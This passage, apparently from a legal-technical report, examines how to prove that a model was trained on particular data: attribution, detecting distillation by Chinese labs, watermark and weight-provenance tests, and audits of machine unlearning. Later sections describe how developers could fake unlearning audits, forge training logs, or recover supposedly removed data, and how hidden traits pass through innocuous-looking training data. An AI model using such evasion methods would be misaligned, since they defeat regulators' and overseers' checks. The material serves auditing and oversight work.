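Searching the training data for the words of the output, without using the model's weights, takes less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, does this in seconds across trillions of tokens. It highlights stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and links them to the documents where they appear.

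Such a match is excellent proof that the text was in the training data, since it is found in the data itself. It doesn't prove that a particular document caused the output, because the same sentence may be in fifty documents, or the model might have written it anyway. Exact matching also misses paraphrases and anything the model learned without copying, such as how much a river view adds to rent.

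The method needs a complete, searchable copy of the training data. The Allen Institute publishes its data, so anyone can check the matches. For most commercial models, only the developer could run the search, so outsiders have to use a substitute for the training data. Ahmed and colleagues describe how researchers extracted text from ChatGPT and compared it with a public collection likely to resemble the secret training data, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The matches were convincing because they were long; shorter ones would have shown only that the text was available online.

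### Questions of degree

Attribution is a poor way to establish that an item was in the training data. Retraining requires that data, and anyone who has it could search it for the item. With an openly released model, Harbour could instead use influence functions to compute the influence of its own leases, approximating the curvature with similar data. But a large score would not be evidence that the leases were in the training data, because the formula returns a number for any text. If the developer never used the text, the number is a rough prediction of what adding it would have done.

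Once it is settled that a model was trained on particular data, attribution can help with questions that the other methods don't address. Suppose a vendor admits using Harbour's leases, and retraining its model without them lowers the rents recommended to a rival by an average of $25 a month per flat. If the rival rented out 300 flats at the original recommendations for a year, its tenants paid an extra $90,000. This assumes that the rival would also have followed the lower recommendations, but it is a reasonable starting point for damages. Pricing models are the most favourable case for attribution, because they can be small enough to retrain many times and their output is already in dollars. S. 232 wouldn't require attribution to establish a violation, but a court would need something like it to make a deletion order proportionate, as Wilf-Townsend proposes.

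Dividing a licence fee among authors is harder, because somebody has to choose which outputs to measure. J.K. Rowling's share will be large if the test prompts ask for stories about wizard schools and close to zero if they ask for tax advice. The developer could sample real users' requests, but those change every month. Attribution also doesn't separate an author's wording from the facts and ideas in the book. A history of the Tudors may greatly improve a chatbot's answers about Henry VIII without the chatbot copying a sentence, and copyright doesn't protect the facts. The parties to a licence can agree to pay for this influence anyway, but a court awarding damages for infringement would have to exclude it, and none of these methods can calculate how much to exclude.

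## Evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs

Training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The company that runs the teacher usually has those answers in its logs, with some record of who asked for them, and most of the public evidence about distillation comes from these logs. Researchers have also built tests that examine the student, but the most reliable ones detect copied weights, which nobody can get from a chatbot's answers.

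### What the American companies reported

In February 2026, three American companies publicly reported attempts to copy their models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). The suspicion dates to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google named no company and blamed such attempts on researchers and private firms around the world.

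Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. In June the company told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more exchanges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven labs.

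| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
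| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. The September report gives more detail about what the labs did with Claude, but much less about how Anthropic identified each one.

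On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. It named five of the same companies and added StepFun, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. In June, a former head of SenseTime's research institute told the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, that distillation is widely used and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

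Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to make these accusations, and so far they have mostly made them to politicians. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that a Chinese compliance specialist thought American companies were lobbying instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear claim. Without a lawsuit there is no discovery, so the accused labs' experts can't examine the logs.

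### What the logs leave open

If Anthropic describes the metadata accurately, the logs are good evidence that people at these labs queried Claude on a huge scale, fairly good evidence of why they did so, and weaker evidence of what the labs then trained on.

Exchanges with a model can contribute to training without becoming training examples themselves. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu had three million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June and used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. It also had Claude grade answers from another American company's model. A grade such as 7 out of 10 can influence the model being trained without adding any of Claude's text to the training data, so a test for Claude's wording might not detect that influence.

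The total volume of exchanges can also overstate how much data one lab obtained. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed by orders of magnitude the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model, estimated separately at 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the three labs' exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, that is roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

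Linking the outputs to a particular model is the hardest part. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. One possible source of evidence is the labs' own requests to Claude. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Such requests could contain file names and training settings, which would connect data to a model far better than a count of exchanges.

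It can even be unclear which model's outputs were used. The White House official who accused Moonshot in July named Fable as the source, but according to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's campaign targeted Opus, an older and weaker line of models. The only attempt on Fable described in the report was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. The official may have had other evidence, but if a sanctions decision depended on which model was the source, officials would need to resolve this discrepancy.

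Logs of a teacher model's use also don't identify developers who obtain its outputs indirectly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The log entry for such a conversation identifies the original user or an intermediary, not SenseTime.

Logs also don't show how much the student model gained. According to CNAS, measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. SCSP, another think tank that takes the threat seriously, acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that distillation is narrowing it.

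### What Chinese developers have published

The people who trained a model provide better evidence of what went into it. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for training smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

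A published method like this identifies the teacher model, the student model and sometimes the number of examples, so nobody has to infer from query patterns that the teacher's outputs were in the training data. It provides little evidence about a company's main commercial models unless the paper is about one of them. It also doesn't settle the legal status of the data. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, and that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions. Somebody would still have to establish whether a university project competes with OpenAI and which terms applied at the time.

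Academics and other outside researchers also routinely distil the big companies' models, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee, and people largely regard this as legitimate. An investigator who relied on published papers would mostly catch developers who saw no reason to hide their distillation.

The government documents in the review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models. Reuters reported that a US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

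### Why resemblance is weak evidence

A model that identifies itself as another model was not necessarily distilled from it. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (TechCrunch, 2024) reported that in December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in five out of eight attempts, which many people took as proof of distillation. The same article reported that Google's Gemini, when prompted in Mandarin, had identified itself as the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, but few people would conclude that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

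In many such cases, the more likely explanation is that the model learned from chatbot output on the web. People post chatbot answers on forums, in articles and in code, and crawlers collect them with other web text. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, ran a detector on 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and reported in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025) that about three-quarters contained some AI-written text. The figure is rough because such detectors make mistakes. Still, a developer that trains on recent web pages will take in a lot of ChatGPT's output even if it has never queried ChatGPT.

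Suppose 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so do 40% of models trained only on recent web pages. If a model calls itself ChatGPT, the odds that it was distilled from ChatGPT then rise by a factor of only 1.5. Similar phrasing, mistakes and benchmark scores are also weak evidence, because models can share them without distillation. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce this pattern, but so would a lab spending limited resources on the most useful skills.

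Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (*Who Taught You That?*, 2025) tried to identify which of several candidate "teacher" models had produced the outputs used to train a "student" model, using only text. Overlap in word sequences was an unreliable guide. Grammatical patterns, such as a habit of following an adjective with two nouns, worked better because students picked up their teacher's preferences. The method assumes that one of the candidates is the teacher, which a court would still have to establish.

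Another problem is that a commercial chatbot's answers may not come from the lab's own model. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. A test of such a service could show a perfect resemblance to Claude even if the lab had never trained its model on Claude's outputs. An expert should therefore test downloaded weights where the lab has released them, as Chinese labs often do.

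### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

The owner of a teacher model can avoid much of this uncertainty by watermarking its outputs. In a common type of watermark, before the model generates each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to label part of the vocabulary "green", then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

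Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that students inherit a faint version of this preference. They had a model with 7 billion weights write watermarked instructions and answers, fine-tuned another 7-billion-weight model on them, and tested whether the student favoured green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a student that never saw the watermark should choose green tokens a quarter of the time, and the test statistic is

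z = (*G* − *n*/4) / √(*n* × 1/4 × 3/4)

where *G* is the number of green tokens among *n*. With 10,000 tokens, chance predicts 2,500 green ones, give or take about 43. A count of 2,700 is 4.6 standard deviations too high, which would happen by luck about twice in a million tests. The expert must count repeated phrases only once, or the p-value will look better than it is.

With access to the student's weights, the researchers got p-values below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried the watermark. The signal was weaker when they could only read the student's answers. The false positive rate is known, as with planted strings, because the key is random and secret, so a model can't favour the watermark's tokens just because it is capable or resembles the teacher.

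Detecting a watermark doesn't show whether a lab collected a million of the teacher model's answers itself or scraped pages where ordinary users had posted theirs. Watermarked text would usually make up a much smaller share of the training data in the second case, particularly of fine-tuning data, so a strong signal suggests deliberate collection but doesn't prove it. A negative result doesn't rule out training on the teacher's outputs if the developer reworded the answers or the teacher's owner never used a watermark.

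### Tests for copied weights

A developer can also make a new model by training another model's weights further, as SpeakLeash did when it built Bielik from a Mistral model. The parent's training data influences the new model much more directly than it would influence a student model. If the FTC ordered the vendor in the Harbour Homes example to delete its pricing model and anything derived from it, the vendor might try to evade the order by briefly training the old weights further and selling the result under a new name.

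*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models began from separate random weights. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so swapping unit 1 with unit 700, along with their connections, changes none of the model's outputs. If the two models began separately, unit 1 in the first is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the second than to resemble unit 700 in the second. The tester shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. The p-value comes from the original order's rank among the shuffled ones, as in the test for planted strings.

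One statistical test compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. Its p-values are exact if the models meet certain assumptions about design and training, regardless of what data either developer used. A second version tolerates changes to a model's design but does not guarantee exact p-values.

Because the test doesn't depend on the training data, it can't detect ordinary distillation. A student model that started from its own random weights and learned everything from Claude's answers would correctly be classed as unrelated. The developer of a closed model can still use the test to look for stolen weights.

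People without access to the models' weights can compare their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses the same prompts on a suspect model, its alleged parent and a group of unrelated models, and counts how often the suspect's next token matches each of the others'. If the suspect matches the alleged parent significantly more often than it matches any of the unrelated models, the test classifies it as derived from that parent. Across more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it identified 80–90% of the derived models.

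Those figures depend on what share of the tested models were derived. Suppose half were, the test identified 85% of them, and 90% of its positives were correct. Its false positive rate would be about 9%. If a regulator used it on a market where one model in twenty was derived, only about a third of the positives would be correct. The choice of unrelated models matters too, since two developers' models will agree more often if they were trained on the same web pages.

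*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data. Models memorize data from late in training slightly better than data from early on. If a developer shuffled its data at random and kept a record of the order, it can test whether a suspect model predicts the later items better. An independently trained model's predictions can't depend on that shuffle, so the p-value is again exact.

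The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases. This version of the test needs the suspect model's token probabilities. The researchers could also run a test on text alone, using several hundred thousand tokens, or only a few hundred if they repeated the last part of the parent's training on reshuffled data. In principle, similar evidence could show that a student model depends on its teacher, but fine-tuned copies are much easier to detect. Only someone who has the parent's training order can run the test, which is another reason for developers to keep signed records.

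### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on traits that are not apparent in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl 12% of the time before fine-tuning and over 60% of the time afterwards.

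The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers seem to carry a signal that only a closely related model can pick up. The paper also proves mathematically that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

So a developer who deletes every recognisable passage from a teacher model's outputs can't be sure of having removed the teacher's influence. This supports Mukherjee and Chang's worry about copyright laundering, at least within a family of models, although the trait transferred here, a preference for owls, isn't copyrighted expression. The effect is of little use as evidence of distillation from a foreign rival, because a Qwen model and Claude don't share starting weights. The paper also offers no detection test or false positive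 rate.

| Method | Access needed | What it detects | Result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark trace (Sander and colleagues) | Watermark key, and preferably the student's weights | Training on marked outputs | p below 0.00001 with 5% marked text | 7 billion weights |
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | Both models' weights | Copied weights | All related pairs found among 210 | 21 open models |
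| Output comparison (Nikolić and colleagues) | Queries to both models and to unrelated ones | Mainly copied and adapted weights | 90–95% of positives correct, 80–90% of derived models found | 30 million to 4 billion weights |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Parent's data order, and the suspect's token probabilities or text | Mainly copied and adapted weights | p of about 10<sup>−8</sup> or less in all but six of over 40 cases | 1 billion to 12 billion weights |
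| Trait transfer (Cloud and colleagues) | Ability to fine-tune and query the student | Influence between related models | Owl preference rose from 12% to over 60% | GPT-4.1 nano, size undisclosed |

### The circumstances in the BLADE Act

Anthropic's disclosures closely fit the BLADE Act's list of circumstances and, in MiniMax's case, include a match with another model's development. Officials would use that list only to infer the purpose of an extraction, and the logs are better evidence of purpose than any test in the table.

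Metadata that leads to named researchers is much stronger evidence than the timing of queries. If a lab releases a model every three months, and officials count any burst of queries in the six weeks before a release as a match, nearly half of all bursts would match by chance. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but many honest customers also switch to a better model on the first day.

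A watermark could link the accounts to a finished model. The September advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A provider could instead give each group of suspected accounts a separate watermark key, which need not make the answers noticeably worse, and test the lab's next open model for all the keys. A positive result for one group's key would connect that group's answers to the model, with a known false positive rate. Text that other users had posted online would carry different keys. Nobody has shown that this works on a model trained with trillions of tokens, but it would give officials stronger evidence than a coincidence of dates.

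The evidence is weakest when a second company trains its model on the first student's outputs. That company may never have queried an American model, which would leave no logs to check, and it may not have copied any weights. Sander and colleagues' main experiment covers only one step from teacher to student. Mukherjee and Chang's proposal would also require a court to decide whether the later model was "principally derived" from the earlier one, but none of these tests measures what share of a model's abilities came from its teacher.

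## Unlearning audits: checking that data has been removed from a model

After finding that a developer trained a model on unlawful data, a court or regulator can order the developer to delete the model, retrain it without the data, or alter it to remove the data's influence. Checking that the developer complied can be harder than proving that it used the data in the first place. Extracting one page of a lease from a model proves that the model retains the lease, but the model may still retain it even if many attempts at extraction fail.

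### The options and their costs

Deleting a model takes no computation, but it also destroys everything the model learned from lawful data. Retraining on the remaining data avoids this loss, but is often too expensive for today's largest models, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

Developers can reduce that expense with a scheme such as SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. Before training, the developer divides its data into separate parts, called shards. It then trains one model on each shard and combines the models' answers. To remove an item, it retrains only the model whose shard contained the item. This gives the same guarantee of removal as full retraining.

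How much retraining is saved depends on where the items are. If a pricing vendor spreads 400 Harbour Homes leases at random over 20 shards, every shard will almost certainly contain some, and the vendor will have to retrain all 20 models. If it keeps each landlord's records in a single shard, it has to retrain only one. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the overhead of such schemes as prohibitive for large language models.

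Approximate unlearning alters the existing weights instead. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted items so that the model gets worse at predicting them. Developers usually also train the model on other data to protect its general ability. Another method subtracts the weight changes that the developer recorded when it first trained on the items. This removal is incomplete because those changes also affected every later step of training.

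The table compares the options for removing the 400 leases, of 2,000 tokens each, from an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses the estimate of six operations per weight per token.

| Option | Operations | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | None | The data has no further effect, if no copies of the model survive |
| Retrain from scratch | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | The deleted files had no effect on the new weights |
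| Retrain one shard of 20 | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | The same, if the developer used shards from the start |
| Approximate unlearning, with ten passes over the leases | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Usually nothing, though some methods come with a statistical bound |

Approximate unlearning takes about a two-millionth of the computation of retraining, so developers have a strong reason to prefer it.

### What successful removal means

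Removal has succeeded if nobody can tell the altered model from one trained without the data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual formal definition. For every set *R* of possible models,

Pr(retrained model is in *R*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(altered model is in *R*) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The definition uses probabilities because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so each run produces a slightly different model.

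If δ is zero, ε limits how much any test can reveal. At ε = 0.1, no test result is more than about 1.1 times as likely for one kind of model as for the other, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from it. At ε = 5, some results could be about 148 times as likely.

A model can meet this definition and still work out a Harbour flat's rent from the flats next door, because a model retrained without Harbour's lease could also do this. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Most training-input rules call for untraining, because they concern particular files.

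Removing one document from a model may not be enough for a tenant who wants a chatbot to stop revealing their income, since the figure could also appear in other documents. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction between removing data from a model and suppressing the model's outputs. Even if a developer removed every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, the model might still produce something that looks like Spiderman.

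An auditor applying the formal definition directly would need to compare many retrained models with many altered ones. But a developer that had already retrained its model would not need the altered one. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) concludes that definitions tied to a retrained model are "generally not auditable" and proposes a criterion based on outputs instead.

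Researchers avoid this problem by testing removal on a small scale. The MUSE benchmark starts with a language model that was trained further on a small collection of texts, such as the Harry Potter novels and related fan pages. It uses each unlearning method to try to remove the novels, then compares the result with a model that was trained further on the fan pages alone. A membership test should do equally well on both models. If it does better on the altered model, traces of the novels remain. If it does much worse, the altered model has become unusually bad at predicting the novels, which also reveals that somebody tried to remove them.

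### Running the removal many times

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes a way to estimate the smallest ε an unlearning method could have. The auditor randomly selects half of a pool of data, trains a model on that half along with the rest of the dataset, and then uses the unlearning method to remove the selected half. The auditor then guesses from the altered model which items in the pool were selected. If the removal worked, about half of the guesses should be right. The more often the auditor guesses correctly, the larger ε must be.

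In a test on a model that classifies small photographs, gradient ascent had an ε of at least 79.5 when the removed photos were chosen at random, and continuing to train on the remaining photos had an ε of at least 81.5. The worst result, 142.5, was for a method with a mathematical guarantee. The proof assumes that the training error has a simple bowl shape, which isn't true of neural networks. Two methods whose guarantees don't need that assumption had very low bounds.

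A low bound means only that the audit found no problem. For one of those two methods, the bound stayed near zero even when the researchers weakened the guarantee to ε = 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. The method may remove far more than its guarantee requires, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains. Results also vary between models. Gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17 on a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

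This audit tests a method, not one company's finished model. The auditor needs the developer's code and data, and enough computing power for dozens of training runs. That is realistic for a small pricing model but not for a large chatbot.

### Removed data that came back

An auditor who has only the altered model can try to get the data back out of it, and this has worked surprisingly often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, did it by rounding the model's weights, a routine step called quantization that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Models altered with methods designed to protect their general ability kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After quantization to 4 bits per weight, they kept 83%.

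This probably happens because these methods change the weights very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and quantization then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.3, the same as without unlearning. A business could accidentally restore the removed data by quantizing a model.

Brief further training can also restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The model scored 64.4% before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on five examples, none from the removed material, raised its score to 62.4%.

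Other studies have found the same pattern. *BLUR* (2025) reports that training on any of the harmless datasets tested partly reversed the removal, and that data overlapping more with the removed material had a stronger effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports recovering removed content by training on separate, harmless data. In an example from *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), three methods appeared to remove Julia Brown's birth year, but after further training all three models gave the correct year, 1989. The question offered four possible years, so any one of the correct answers could have been a guess.

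Feng and colleagues warn that such tests can teach the model the answers. When they further trained a model on questions about some fictional authors, it got better at questions about other fictional authors, even though the model had been released before those authors were invented. Long prompts can have a similar effect. In one earlier test, an optimised prompt of 100 tokens raised an altered model's score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that the prompt could carry about 1,500 bits, which is enough to encode that many correct answers, since doing so takes only about 1,430.

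The auditor could control for this by giving the same further training to a model that was never trained on the removed data, and comparing how fast the two improve. That again requires the second model that auditors usually lack. A similar model from another developer might be a rough substitute if its training data is known.

Some newer methods make removed facts harder to recover. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers removed facts on five topics from a model, then retrained it on two of them. On the other three topics, the model answered only 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Quantization recovered none of the removed facts. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the recovery methods the researchers tried.

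### Fake removals and honest failures

A developer can also fake audit results. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made image models give the answers an auditor would expect after data had been removed, while leaving the models' internal processing of images unchanged. About 97% of these fakes passed checks based on outputs.

Comparing the internal calculations of the old and new models worked much better. This method rejected more than 99% of the fakes, and its overall accuracy was 98.9% for the removal of whole categories and 94.9% for the removal of individual images. But the auditor needs both models and has to trust that the developer handed over the ones it actually used. If a regulator had the old model destroyed immediately, this comparison would be impossible.

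An honest developer can fail an audit that relies on membership tests if the training data still contains near-duplicates of the removed text. Liu and colleagues found that near-duplicates cause false positives in four tests besides LiRA. Set for a false positive rate of 5%, these tests wrongly flagged between 58% and 97% of news articles that had near-duplicates in the training data. A developer could therefore remove a newspaper's article, retrain from scratch, and still fail because the training data includes copies of the story from other websites.

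A developer that shares or publishes the versions of a model from before and after a removal creates a privacy risk, because others may be able to use them to reconstruct the removed data. *TRACE* (2026) used both versions to reconstruct removed texts. After one approximate removal method, it reconstructed 51.25% of the texts exactly with access to the weights and 27.5% without it. After retraining, the figure was 5%.

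*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on models of three sizes. None could simultaneously remove the data, preserve the model's other abilities, resist membership tests and give users verifiable evidence of the removal. The paper proposes giving the altered model a signal that an auditor with internal access can detect but the public can't. The signal would show that the developer had processed the right items, but a dishonest developer could presumably add it without removing the data.

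### Why the weights can't settle the question

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no test of the finished model can prove that an item was removed, because training with or without that item can produce the same weights.

For example, the simplest pricing model has one weight, for the average rent. Each training step moves the weight towards the average of a small batch of leases. A batch with rents of $2,000 and $2,600 has exactly the same effect as one with rents of $2,200 and $2,400, because both average $2,300. If the $2,600 lease belongs to Harbour, the vendor can keep its model and write a false training log that lists the second batch in place of the first. Anyone who repeats that step using the false log will get the same result. Thudi and colleagues call this "forging".

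In a large network, the substitute batch has to match the effect on millions or billions of weights at once. But each update is still an average over the batch, and the averages of large random batches are close to one another. If σ² measures how much the updates from single items vary, and *b* is the number of items in a batch, then

Pr(a batch's update is at least *d* away from the overall average) ≤ σ² / (*b* × *d*²)

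With σ² = 1 and *d* = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 items and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two batches that are both within *d* of the overall average are within 2*d* of each other, so a verifier that tolerates an error of that size will accept one in place of the other. Verifiers usually have to tolerate some error, because repeated runs on the same hardware can differ slightly. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, a developer that can choose its batch size and collect unlimited data can find a dataset for which forging works. In an experiment on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they matched the original updates to within about 10<sup>−6</sup> using batches of 1,000.

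If they are right, a developer could do nothing and truthfully say that training without the data might have produced the same weights. A log of the data and saved copies of the weights wouldn't show that the developer had done nothing. They conclude that a developer can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and that the procedure has to be open to outside scrutiny.

### Replies to the argument

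Most of the replies are about how closely a forged batch can match the original. Baluta and colleagues argued that a verifier with the original hardware, software and random settings should accept no error, and proved that existing forging methods can't meet that standard.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that honest re-runs can match exactly on the same hardware if the verifier turns off certain automatic speed settings. Even honest runs differ on a different chip, but the differences are tiny. With the speed settings on, re-runs of a digit-reading network on the same chip differed by about 10<sup>−8</sup>, a hundred times less than the forging errors in Thudi and colleagues' experiment on the same kind of network.

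Suliman and colleagues tested forging on models with up to 5.7 million weights. When they replaced every item in a batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than in honest re-runs, so a verifier would easily notice. When they replaced one item in a batch of 100 and used bfloat16, a less precise number format, some errors were no larger than in honest re-runs. This is a serious gap because one person's data will rarely make up more than a tiny part of any batch. However, the forger must succeed at every step that used the item, and the errors varied widely during training.

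Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that only a vanishingly small share of possible data could imitate a given update. They infer that a forger would need strange-looking data, which a statistical check could detect. The proof shows that a randomly chosen item is very unlikely to work, but a forger searches for one that does. The substitutes in Thudi and colleagues' experiment were ordinary digits from the same dataset.

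*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) accepts the argument about forging and concludes that people should worry about what a model produces, not whose data it was trained on. That focus makes sense for a rule against revealing personal data, but it doesn't help with a rule like S. 232, which depends on the training data.

A better answer is to make the procedure hard to forge. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which would help because the developer couldn't choose convenient batches afterwards. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a developer carried out an unlearning procedure, with defences against two known forging methods.

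Even when an audit uses a cryptographic proof, a developer that sees the auditor's test data first can prepare its training data to pass. The developer should therefore have to commit to its data or model before seeing the test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined earlier schemes for certifying models and found that most either didn't specify when the developer sees the test data or required trusting the developer's data or model.

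Thudi and colleagues seem to be right that an auditor can't prove data was removed by examining the finished model. But if the model writes out word for word a lease that the developer claims to have removed, that disproves the claim, and a forged log won't help the developer.

### Erasing one person's data

An outsider can sometimes show that a developer failed to erase a person's data, but can rarely confirm that the data was erased. Membership tests miss most documents that appeared only once in the training data, so they would probably miss a tenant's record even if the developer had ignored the tenant's request to erase it.

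The EDPB's test is somewhat easier to apply, because it depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to recover the data. An auditor can try to recover it through extraction, quantization and brief further training. If all three fail, that is useful evidence that recovery is unlikely.

Retraining gives more certainty, but only about the files that the developer found and deleted.

### Destroying a model

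Anybody can confirm that a company has stopped offering a model, but not that it has deleted every copy of the weights. Under its orders, the FTC relies largely on the company's sworn statement that it has done so. If the company has already published the weights, deleting its own copies does not affect those that other people have downloaded.

A regulator could make cheating riskier by keeping a sealed copy of the model, or having a court keep one. If the company later released a suspiciously similar product, an expert could compare the two using Zhu and colleagues' test for copied weights. A match would be strong evidence that the company had kept the old model. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would be safer to store, particularly if the model contains personal data, but it would match only an exact copy.

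### Retraining on permitted data only

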